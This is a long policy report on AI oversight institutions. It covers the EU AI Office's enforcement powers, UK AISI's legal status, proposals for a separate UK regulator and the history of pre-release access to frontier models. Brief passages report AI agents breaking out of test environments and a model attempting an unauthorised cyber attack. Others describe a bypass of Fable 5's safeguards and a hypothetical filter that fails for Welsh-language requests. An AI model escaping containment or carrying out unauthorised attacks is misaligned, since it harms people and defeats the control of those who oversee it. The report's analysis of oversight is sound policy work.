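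Two of the Office's six units do most of this work, and the people who test a model seem to take part in deciding what happens to the company. When the Commission announced the structure in May 2024, it gave investigations and sanctions to a unit for regulation and compliance and set up a separate one for AI safety, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But 80,000 Hours' careers page, *European Union, AI Office*, describes the safety unit as implementing and enforcing the rules on general-purpose models itself. The unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, described its work in the same way at an event in London early in 2026. He said the unit was already in discussions with most of the leading providers and could move on to formal requests, access to models, corrective measures and, as a last resort, fines.

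The Commission's AI safety unit has few staff. Shortly before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that it had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández). The safety and compliance units together had 71 staff, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to open during 2027, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis). AP reported that an expansion of similar size, 38, was already under way. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

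A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

The Office's remaining units work mainly on promoting and applying AI, in fields such as robotics and health. The Office may one day have to take a model off the European market, but it is also supposed to help European businesses adopt AI faster. A body can both test models and enforce rules without promoting AI, so a government that copied the EU's powers could leave promotion to another body.

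### Britain's unfinished plan

Britain came close to changing its institute's legal status in 2024, though ministers never proposed powers like those in the AI Act. Labour won that year's general election after promising binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the promise on 17 July. Nine days later, Kyle (2024) told parliament in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the legislation would also put the institute on a "statutory footing", with a "permanent remit" to make AI safer. He said a consultation would follow shortly.

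At a Financial Times conference in November, Kyle said that the voluntary agreements on testing were working but that the law should make them binding for leading developers, as Tech Monitor reported. The same bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, meaning a state-funded body that runs itself outside a ministry. He wanted it to have "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. In December he reassured developers that the conditions on safety testing would not become stricter once they were law, according to *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024).

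The government was still promising the bill on 3 February 2025, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. In it, the government spoke of binding requirements on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful systems and of a stronger role for the institute. By that July, ministers asked about powers for the institute were pointing to existing regulators instead. No bill had followed by the end of November 2026. Ministers had meanwhile changed the institute's name and parent department by announcement, and a statute might have made those changes harder.

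### Statutory footing is not power over companies

Kyle's plan shows how easily people confuse two reforms, either of which could be made without the other. Putting an institute on a statutory footing mostly protects it from ministers, who would need parliament's approval to abolish it or rewrite its remit. Giving it power over companies lets it compel them to act.

The published plan would have put the institute on a statutory footing without giving it the power to demand models from developers. Companies would have had binding duties, but Kyle's July statement did not name the body that would enforce them. In a later reply to a Commons committee, the government described the footing as a way to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

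The Tony Blair Institute recommended making the AI institute independent in law but not a regulator, which it argued would undermine the body's "trusted position" with industry. Its model was the National Data Guardian, an official who issues guidance on health data and has statutory independence from the health department but no regulatory powers, which belong to the data protection regulator. Its paper also warned against delaying independence. An earlier government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent but never did, and the paper's contributors thought this made it less effective.

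| Body or plan | Basis in law | Independent of ministers or the executive | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI in 2026 | No | No | No |
| Kyle's 2024 plan for the institute | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Tony Blair Institute's proposal | Yes | Yes | No |
| National Data Guardian | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | No, part of the Commission | Yes |

The debate still confuses legal powers with independence. When Onwurah asked about a statutory footing for the institute, Narayan replied that its access was already unparalleled. That might be a reason not to give it powers to compel access, but it has little bearing on whether the institute needs protection from ministers, who had already dropped bias from its work without asking parliament. The EU's example also provides evidence about powers but almost none about independence, because the AI Office is part of the executive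 that directs it.

### Uncertain science as legal evidence

Critics of a combined body worry that its testers would be less willing to report uncertain findings. A tester who only advises can write that a model might be able to help with a cyber attack, that the result held in some runs and not others, and that nobody is sure why. If the same result could take a product off the market, testers might report only what they could defend in court, and early warnings are often the hardest findings to defend.

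Companies might also keep their doubts to themselves, because Article 101 allows fines for negligently supplying incorrect information, and an engineer's guess about why a model behaved strangely could be wrong.

The EU's rules partly address this. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk if there is a serious and substantiated concern, without proof that the model will cause harm. A well-documented but uncertain result could meet that standard. The Commission can also match its response to the strength of the evidence, starting with a conversation and asking for a withdrawal only when milder steps are not enough. Because a fine requires intention or negligence, an engineer's careful but mistaken answer should not lead to one.

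Testers also keep some privacy. When the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the case file, but the July regulation excludes the internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. Staff can therefore argue about a result in writing without showing those arguments to the company. But the company may never learn that some of the testers doubted the result. The regulation also does not settle how much of the raw record of a test counts as internal, and a company contesting a finding would want to see that record.

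### Litigation and research time

The EU's rules give some idea of how long a fair hearing can take. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The two sides may then dispute which documents are confidential. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and time while a case is before the court does not count. The company could easily have replaced the model several times before it is fined.

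Such a case would also take researchers away from testing. As a hypothetical example, if the safety unit had 40 people and a contested case occupied eight of them for a year, the unit would lose a fifth of its capacity that year. It has little capacity to spare. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Supporters can reply that most of these procedures apply to fines, not testing. The July regulation allows the Commission to request information, run evaluations and ask for measures before opening proceedings. Binding commitments can also end a dispute without a finding of guilt. A legal team could handle the remaining cases, though scientists would still have to explain their results to the lawyers.

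Christoph also points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Within months of its main duties taking effect, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, Meta and others followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that the platforms still took the rules more seriously, although he gives no measure of the change. The team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Office's and had experience with competition cases, so the AI Office may find it harder to have the same effect.

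### Who judges the tests?

The most difficult objection is that a combined body would judge its own work. The AI Office develops tests for general-purpose models, helps draft the code of practice and investigates companies that may have broken the rules. A company that thinks a test exaggerates a danger has to complain to the office that designed the test and may already have acted on the result.

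Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, has almost the opposite concern. She argues that the Office holds companies to definitions they have partly set themselves, including what counts as safe and when a company has tested enough. She proposes classifying these choices publicly, so that the Office can see and compare them without dictating them. Both problems are real, and solving one can make the other worse, because the more the Office replaces the companies' standards with its own, the more often it will have to judge tests that it wrote.

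Independent experts offer one check. Before appointing any, the Commission has to consider their ties to the company over at least the previous 12 months, and the company can object in writing. But the check is not fully independent of the Office's own process, because the scientific panel can warn about a model and the Commission can then appoint members of the same panel, without an open call, to evaluate it. Those members might well be the best-qualified people available, but they would be testing a suspicion that their own panel had raised.

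Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions under the Act in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which can review all of them according to Recital 169 in the Act's preamble. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Article 94 adds procedural rights taken from an earlier EU law on the supervision of products. Judges are good at deciding whether a company had a fair hearing and whether the Commission explained its reasons. They are less well placed to decide whether a hacking test measures what it is meant to, and would probably have to rely on experts from the same small pool.

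Separating the teams inside the organisation would be a stronger safeguard. Testers could sign off their results before enforcers saw them, and a third group could hear complaints about methods. The Office's two units could develop in this direction, though having 71 people between them leaves little room for a third. Separation would also reduce the advantage of combining the jobs, because enforcers who could not discuss a case freely with the testers would have to work from a written report, much as a separate regulator would.

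A government could also give its institute only the powers to demand information and test models, similar to those in Articles 91 and 92, and leave measures and penalties to a court or another agency. The institute could then insist on seeing an unwilling company's model without having to judge the company afterwards. But the institute's staff, who would understand the danger best, would still have to persuade the court or agency to act.

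## The case for a separate regulator that uses the institute's evidence

A government could keep its institute as a scientific body and give the legal powers to a separate regulator. The regulator could fine a company or stop a release, and the institute's researchers would continue testing and advising without preparing enforcement cases. Two parliamentary committees and the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed versions of this for Britain in the second half of 2026, and the Australian government announced a regulator of its own.

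Supporters of a separate regulator all think that advice is not enough. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie responds to people who believe UK AISI already protects the country from dangerous models. Ritchie argues that somebody needs the authority to order the necessary measures, which could range from better safeguards to blocking some models from being built. Supporters of a combined body would agree, but the two sides disagree over whether the scientists should give the orders.

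### The Commons committee's plan

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held its first hearing on the subject on 13 October 2026. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard last from UK AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later, the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the first in a series of reports.

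The developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's account of the evidence, each company has its own threshold for what is unsafe and judges for itself whether its models meet it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If UK AISI thinks a model's safeguards are too weak and the company disagrees, the company can release the model anyway.

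The committee would therefore have ministers set the limits, because they answer to Parliament. UK AISI would supply the evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. For example, a minister might decide that no company may release a model that can carry out the 32-step network attack unless certain protections are in place. UK AISI could advise on whether anyone can measure that ability reliably, and the regulator would apply the limit to each new model.

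The regulator that SCL describes could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The powers over training and testing matter because some dangers appear before release. The committee points to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, which a check on the day of release would have come too late to prevent. The regulator would also need to act before some open-weight models are published, since a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

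A significant change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Otherwise a company could pass with strict safeguards and loosen them afterwards.

The committee also wants companies, the public and Parliament to know who sets each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it. This partly solves the EU AI Office's problem of judging its own tests. A company could take a limit it thought too strict to ministers, and it could dispute a test it thought was wrong without asking the testers to rule on their own work. The weakness is that the three bodies can blame one another. After an accident, ministers could say the evidence was poor, the institute could say ministers had set the limit too high, and the regulator could say it had only applied the limit.

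### Who could demand to see a model?

The committee lists the lack of statutory powers to access models second among ten gaps, but it would fill this gap indirectly. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". The regulator would enforce these requirements, so it would presumably hold the power to compel access. SCL mentions no such power for UK AISI.

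A bill would have to specify whether "independent evaluators" includes the institute. If the term does, UK AISI would gain guaranteed access to models and leave the regulator to deal with any company that refused. If the term covers only private evaluators, they would have a legal right to see models while the government's own testers still relied on companies' goodwill.

According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when someone identifies a harm. The regulator could obtain a model and hand it to UK AISI, so that AISI would never have to threaten a company itself, though the company would still know who had ordered the test and why.

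Private evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they can keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark alongside recommendations from an expert panel convened by the state's governor. The panel wants California to license auditors and to have the power to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which now choose and hire their own. The Commons committee's plan would need something similar, because a company that can pick its verifier has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

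### One regulator for frontier models or for all AI?

Two months before the Commons committee reported, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, asked for a much broader regulator. Its examples were mostly of AI in ordinary use, such as systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, or flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

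A law would establish this regulator as an independent body and set out its powers. The regulator would receive people's concerns about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It could also test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*.

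The Joint Committee wants to shift responsibility towards the companies that build AI. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), it made 20 recommendations, which would require due diligence from both developers and the organisations that use their systems, with duties that increase with the level of risk. The committee would also ban some practices outright, after a public consultation on the details. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists subliminal techniques and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence among them.

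| Proposal | What it covers | Access for testing | Main powers of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons business committee, November 2026 | Designated high-risk systems | Developers must give independent evaluators access | Pause training, delay or prohibit deployment, suspend services |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | AI in all sectors, with stricter duties for higher risks | Regulator can test systems before release | Set codes of practice, withdraw systems, impose sanctions |
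| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2026 | AI developers | Regulator can compel access | Set conditions for release, intervene when someone identifies a harm |
| Australian government, November 2026 | Frontier AI companies | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Enforce safety and security standards |

UK AISI can supply less of a regulator's evidence if the regulator's job is broader. A regulator for frontier models would mostly need to know about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, which the institute already studies. The Joint Committee's regulator would also need to know whether a recruitment tool discriminates against women. Ministers took bias out of UK AISI's work in 2025, so that regulator would have to find other testers or persuade ministers to restore it.

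A narrow regulator would also have gaps. At a UK parliamentary hearing in October 2025, a witness criticised the government's planned AI bill for covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT. The Commons committee's phrase "designated high-risk systems" could draw the same complaint, depending on which systems ministers designated.

The committees also disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Sobel wants the regulator to set policy, whereas the Commons committee leaves the decision to ministers. An elected minister has a better claim to make it, but one who is also trying to attract investment from AI companies may be tempted to set lenient limits, and under the Commons plan the regulator could only enforce those limits.

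According to Piper Alderman, Australia's government announced on 10 November that frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new AI safety regulator would enforce these requirements. A parliamentary committee has since recommended more money for the country's AI safety institute and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". None of this is law yet, so there is no evidence yet from Australia on how well a separate regulator and an institute work together.

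### The British government's response

By the beginning of December 2026, British ministers had not accepted either committee's proposal for a regulator. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, wrote to ask about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government was examining how "existing institutions" and the regulatory framework needed to respond. He did not mention creating a new institution, though he did not rule it out.

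The government had until 14 November to answer the Joint Committee, but the deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Privacy International and others have since written to the prime minister and Narayan to protest. If the usual two months also apply to the Commons committee's report, the government's reply is due in mid-January 2027.

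Burnham's statement on 30 November came between the two deadlines. It followed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter in which UK AISI's directors warned him about the limits of current safety techniques. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Burnham said that attackers had used AI tools against the department and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

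Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is being used for good. The points about incidents and independent experts are close to what the Commons committee wants in British law. But 10 Downing Street presents all four as aims for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, which Burnham hopes they will sign at a summit in November 2027. For Britain, he announced two steps that don't need a new law: a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and an offer to companies of UK AISI's help with evaluation.

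The Commons committee had said twelve days earlier that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Such an agreement is far from certain, since President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as the Associated Press noted in its report on Burnham's statement. Burnham may still move towards a regulator. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Downing Street feels it must "show that it has a grip on the issue". Ministers could use a Cabinet committee to settle the contents of a bill or to put one off.

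### Would companies still see the institute as an enforcer?

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) writes that UK AISI is already "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. A separate regulator would make the institute's position harder. If the regulator acts on the institute's tests, companies may treat the institute as part of the enforcement system and tell it less. A regulator that ignores those tests would need its own experts, so the country would have to pay for a second team when it already struggles to staff one.

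The Commons committee was aware of the risk. It called the institute's work "invaluable", said that voluntary cooperation had made it possible, and wanted to protect both that cooperation and the institute's access to talent. Keeping the regulator separate is one way to do this. The plan can also keep the institute at some distance from individual cases, because the institute's evidence would inform ministers' decisions about acceptable risk, while independent evaluators would check the claims about each model. A company's engineer could then admit to UK AISI that one of its tests was too easy, and the institute could use this to advise ministers on better tests without exposing the company to a penalty.

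But the same committee complained that nothing has to happen when public and company assessments of a model differ. In Britain, UK AISI produces the public assessments of frontier models. A regulator could act on a disagreement only if it knew about it, so the institute would have to share at least some of its results, and companies would again have a reason to be careful about what they told the institute.

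In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells UK AISI during voluntary testing that a model's filter against hacking requests fails when someone writes in Welsh. The independent evaluator tests only in English and finds nothing wrong. If the institute doesn't tell the regulator, the regulator allows the release of a model that another public body knows to be unsafe, which a minister would find hard to defend after an attack. Telling the regulator may delay the company's launch, and its engineers will probably share less with the institute next time.

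Other fields have rules that limit what experts tell regulators. A rule that let the institute pass on only the gravest findings would leave the problem largely in place, because the gravest weaknesses are the ones companies most want to hide. The committee's other proposals may help more. Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, along with protected channels for whistleblowers, would make a hidden weakness more likely to come out, whatever the company had told UK AISI. In the earlier worked example, they would raise q, the chance of detection.

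The institute could also supply the regulator with methods and keep its findings about particular models to itself. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute recommended something similar. It wanted UK AISI to advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety tools and support third-party assessments. UK AISI would develop a test for hacking skill, for example, and a licensed evaluator would run it on each model for the regulator. Information that companies gave UK AISI voluntarily would not be used for enforcement. This option probably separates the two bodies most clearly, but it would leave the official tests to private evaluators, who depend on companies for work and may be less skilled than UK AISI's staff.

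A separate regulator would still need some experts to judge whether an evaluator chose hard enough tests and ran them often enough, and whether a single alarming result was a fluke. Reading a test report critically takes fewer people than running the test, so the regulator might manage with a small team, perhaps partly on loan from UK AISI. But staff on loan would bring their knowledge of particular companies, and a company might doubt that they could keep it to themselves.

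### Cost, delay and overlap

Salaries are unlikely to be the regulator's main expense. Suppose it employed 71 people, as many as the EU AI Office has in its safety and compliance units, at an assumed £150,000 each including overheads. They would cost about £10.7 million a year, roughly a sixth of UK AISI's budget. Computing and legal costs would add to this. If the regulator recruited good testers from the institute, their loss would be harder to bear than the expense.

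Existing regulators are short of money too. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, and they told the Joint Committee in February 2026 that a lack of resources was their greatest difficulty, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They warned that statutory powers alone would not solve the problem. If a government set up a new regulator without giving the existing ones more money, it might improve the supervision of models but do nothing for people harmed by how an employer or a bank uses one.

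Delay is a stronger objection. The Commons committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, but Parliament would then have to pass it, and ministers would have to appoint and staff the regulator. Ludlam and colleagues argue that the Joint Committee's proposed act would also take time to draft and implement, so it could not deal with immediate risks. Britain has been waiting since 2024 for an AI bill that ministers promised. The Tony Blair Institute suggested saving time by having Parliament pass a short, flexible law and letting others fill in and update the technical details, such as thresholds and the form of access. Parliament would then have less say over the thresholds, although the Commons committee wants politicians to be accountable for them.

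A regulator could also slow down releases. Ludlam and colleagues report worries in the technology sector that heavy regulation would stifle innovation. Companies update their models constantly, and under the Commons plan only a "material" change would trigger a new assessment, so the delay would depend largely on how "material" was defined. The regulator would soon have a backlog if the word covered every update, but companies could avoid assessment when it mattered most if they decided for themselves which changes were material.

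The objection about overlap applies mainly to the Joint Committee's regulator. Ludlam and colleagues point out that a single body for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to understand AI in both hospitals and law firms. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told the Joint Committee that the privacy problems AI creates were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. The Joint Committee responds that someone needs to coordinate the regulators because harms now fall between their remits.

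A regulator for frontier models would overlap less with existing regulators, which oversee particular uses of AI. Some cases would still concern both, such as when a fault in a model causes a bank's chatbot to give customers bad advice. A bill would have to say which regulator acts first in those cases.

Under every version of the plan, a British regulator would have limited power over models developed abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. The regulator could keep a foreign model off the British market, but it would struggle to pause the model's training in California or to stop people downloading open weights that a Chinese company had published. Australia has the same difficulty, and its parliamentary committee suggests that companies training models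 abroad could meet the Australian requirements through the international network of institutes, according to Piper Alderman. A British regulator could likewise accept tests by a partner institute, though ministers might hesitate to rely on American tests after the reported White House request in September.

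## How much access voluntary agreements have secured

Between 2023 and 2026, voluntary agreements gave UK AISI early access to many of the leading models, including one that reportedly no other government body outside the US had. But they did not secure access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. That month, the White House reportedly asked two American companies to let American agencies review their new models first.

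Letters, speeches and statements to Parliament document some of these events. Other details, including much of the usual account of the September dispute, come only from officials who spoke anonymously to newspapers.

### The pledges and the first two years

In June 2023 Sunak said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. At the Bletchley summit that November, a larger group of companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. The companies did not promise access a set number of days before launch or to a particular version of the model, and they faced no penalty for releasing a model without sharing it. A company could arguably have honoured "early or priority access" by giving the testers a better connection after launch.

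In April 2024 Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the British institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to it. Cooperation improved that summer, when Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. By the end of the year the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

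Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and, according to Time magazine, shared it with UK AISI only after the release. In August, a group of 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments over the launch. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments.

The institute published results for five models in May 2024, and in April 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that it had tested more than 30. This total is weak evidence of access before release, because an institute can test any model on the market without the company's help. It also leaves out the models that companies did not share.

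### Mythos and the American export order

The institute's greatest success was getting access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. No other government organisation outside the US received the model for safety testing, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express, and CEPA gives a similar account. The model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cyber security agency began testing a later version, Mythos 5, only in September, after months of talks.

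On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release. Four days earlier, the US government had shown how easily it could end such access. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic responded by suspending access for all its customers.

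The order followed a warning that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and in July the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. The original order was worded broadly enough to include British testers. Whatever happened to their access in June, they had Mythos 5 at some point, because in October the AI Security Institute published a study of why the model had attempted an unauthorised attack during an incident there.

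Before the export order, the institute mainly needed a company to be willing to give it access. Afterwards, a voluntary agreement could guarantee less, because even a willing company might need Washington's permission. Companies would also have the order in mind when the White House made even an informal request. According to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that the administration was already deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models. The White House called the companies' participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

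In August the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest AI models, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

### Mythos 5.1 and the director's letter

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had given the model to American organisations comparable to UK AISI, but not to UK AISI itself. The newspaper's sources, unnamed British officials, feared that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

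The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter. This is the best-documented refusal in the institute's history, and the letter suggests that the restriction was not aimed at Britain in particular.

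De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He said its relationships with companies allowed it to test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is a lower standard than testing every frontier model. It may be enough to track general AI progress, since rival models often gain similar skills at about the same time, but it would not reveal a fault in the safeguards of a model the institute had not tested.

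Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less clear. The company declined to comment to the Financial Times, though it had said at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Some officials in London suspected that the US had requested this, but the newspaper could not confirm it. Anthropic also gave UK AISI no explanation, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit.

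Later accounts were more definite than this evidence supports. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that a White House request led Anthropic to stop the British review, while Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed" the request. The request is a plausible explanation, especially after the export order in June, but no named official has confirmed it.

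The press also described the refusal as unprecedented. The Financial Times reported that no company had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with the reports about Gemini 2.5 Pro. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that Anthropic had never left the institute out before. Even this is probably true only from mid-2024, after the period that Politico described. Withholding Mythos 5.1 looks more like a break in two years of fairly regular cooperation than the first failure of the voluntary system.

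### The reported White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the British testers until a US review. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

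A British official, also unnamed, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that the institute continued to work closely with both companies and with the US.

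Sources in both governments therefore support the claim that there was a request, so it is probably true. There is much less evidence about when the request began, which models it covered and whether the companies complied. The American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. Perhaps American agencies had finished reviewing Astra in time, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official said.

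The White House reportedly asked for a delay, though LBC called it a "ban". A delay can have the same effect as a ban on pre-deployment access. Suppose a company has a model ready for outside testers 21 days before launch. If American agencies take 15 days, the British have six left, and if the American review lasts until launch day, they have none.

Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were already on sale when Politico published its story, so UK AISI could by then have tested them as an ordinary customer. Neither the companies nor the British government said publicly whether the institute had received them earlier. The request may have prevented the institute from testing Mythos 5.1, but it is uncertain whether it prevented any other tests.

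### How access returned

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) but got no immediate response from spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic.

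The next day, Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that the government had been working with the US and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying.

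The carefully chosen word "retain" implies that Britain never lost access. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1. The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, proves little about the reported request, because Google makes it and the request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models the institute was testing, so it is unclear from the speech whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

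Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between two news reports, Politico's on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. If the American request also explains the refusal of access to Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, counting from that model's launch. OpenAI may never have stopped sharing its models.

The table gives the main cases for which there is public evidence.

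| Date | Model | Access for UK AISI | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | New models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic | None before release | Unnamed people, in Politico |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | After release | Time magazine |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 | Before release | An MP's question, which Narayan neither confirmed nor denied |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Yes, though Anthropic withheld it from the public | The institute's published results and press reports |
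| By June 2026 | Fable | Before release | A minister in the House of Lords |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Before release | The director's letter and the Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Withheld at launch | The director's letter |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unknown | Unnamed officials describe a request to hold back new models |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Testing under way | Narayan's speech |

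### What the access allowed

A "yes" in such a table can hide large differences in what testers were able to do, including how long they had to test. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but press accounts leave out how long the testers had already had it. The model completed the network attack in three of ten attempts, which proves it could do so but gives only a rough estimate of how reliably. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Narrowing that range would take more runs, which need time and computing power.

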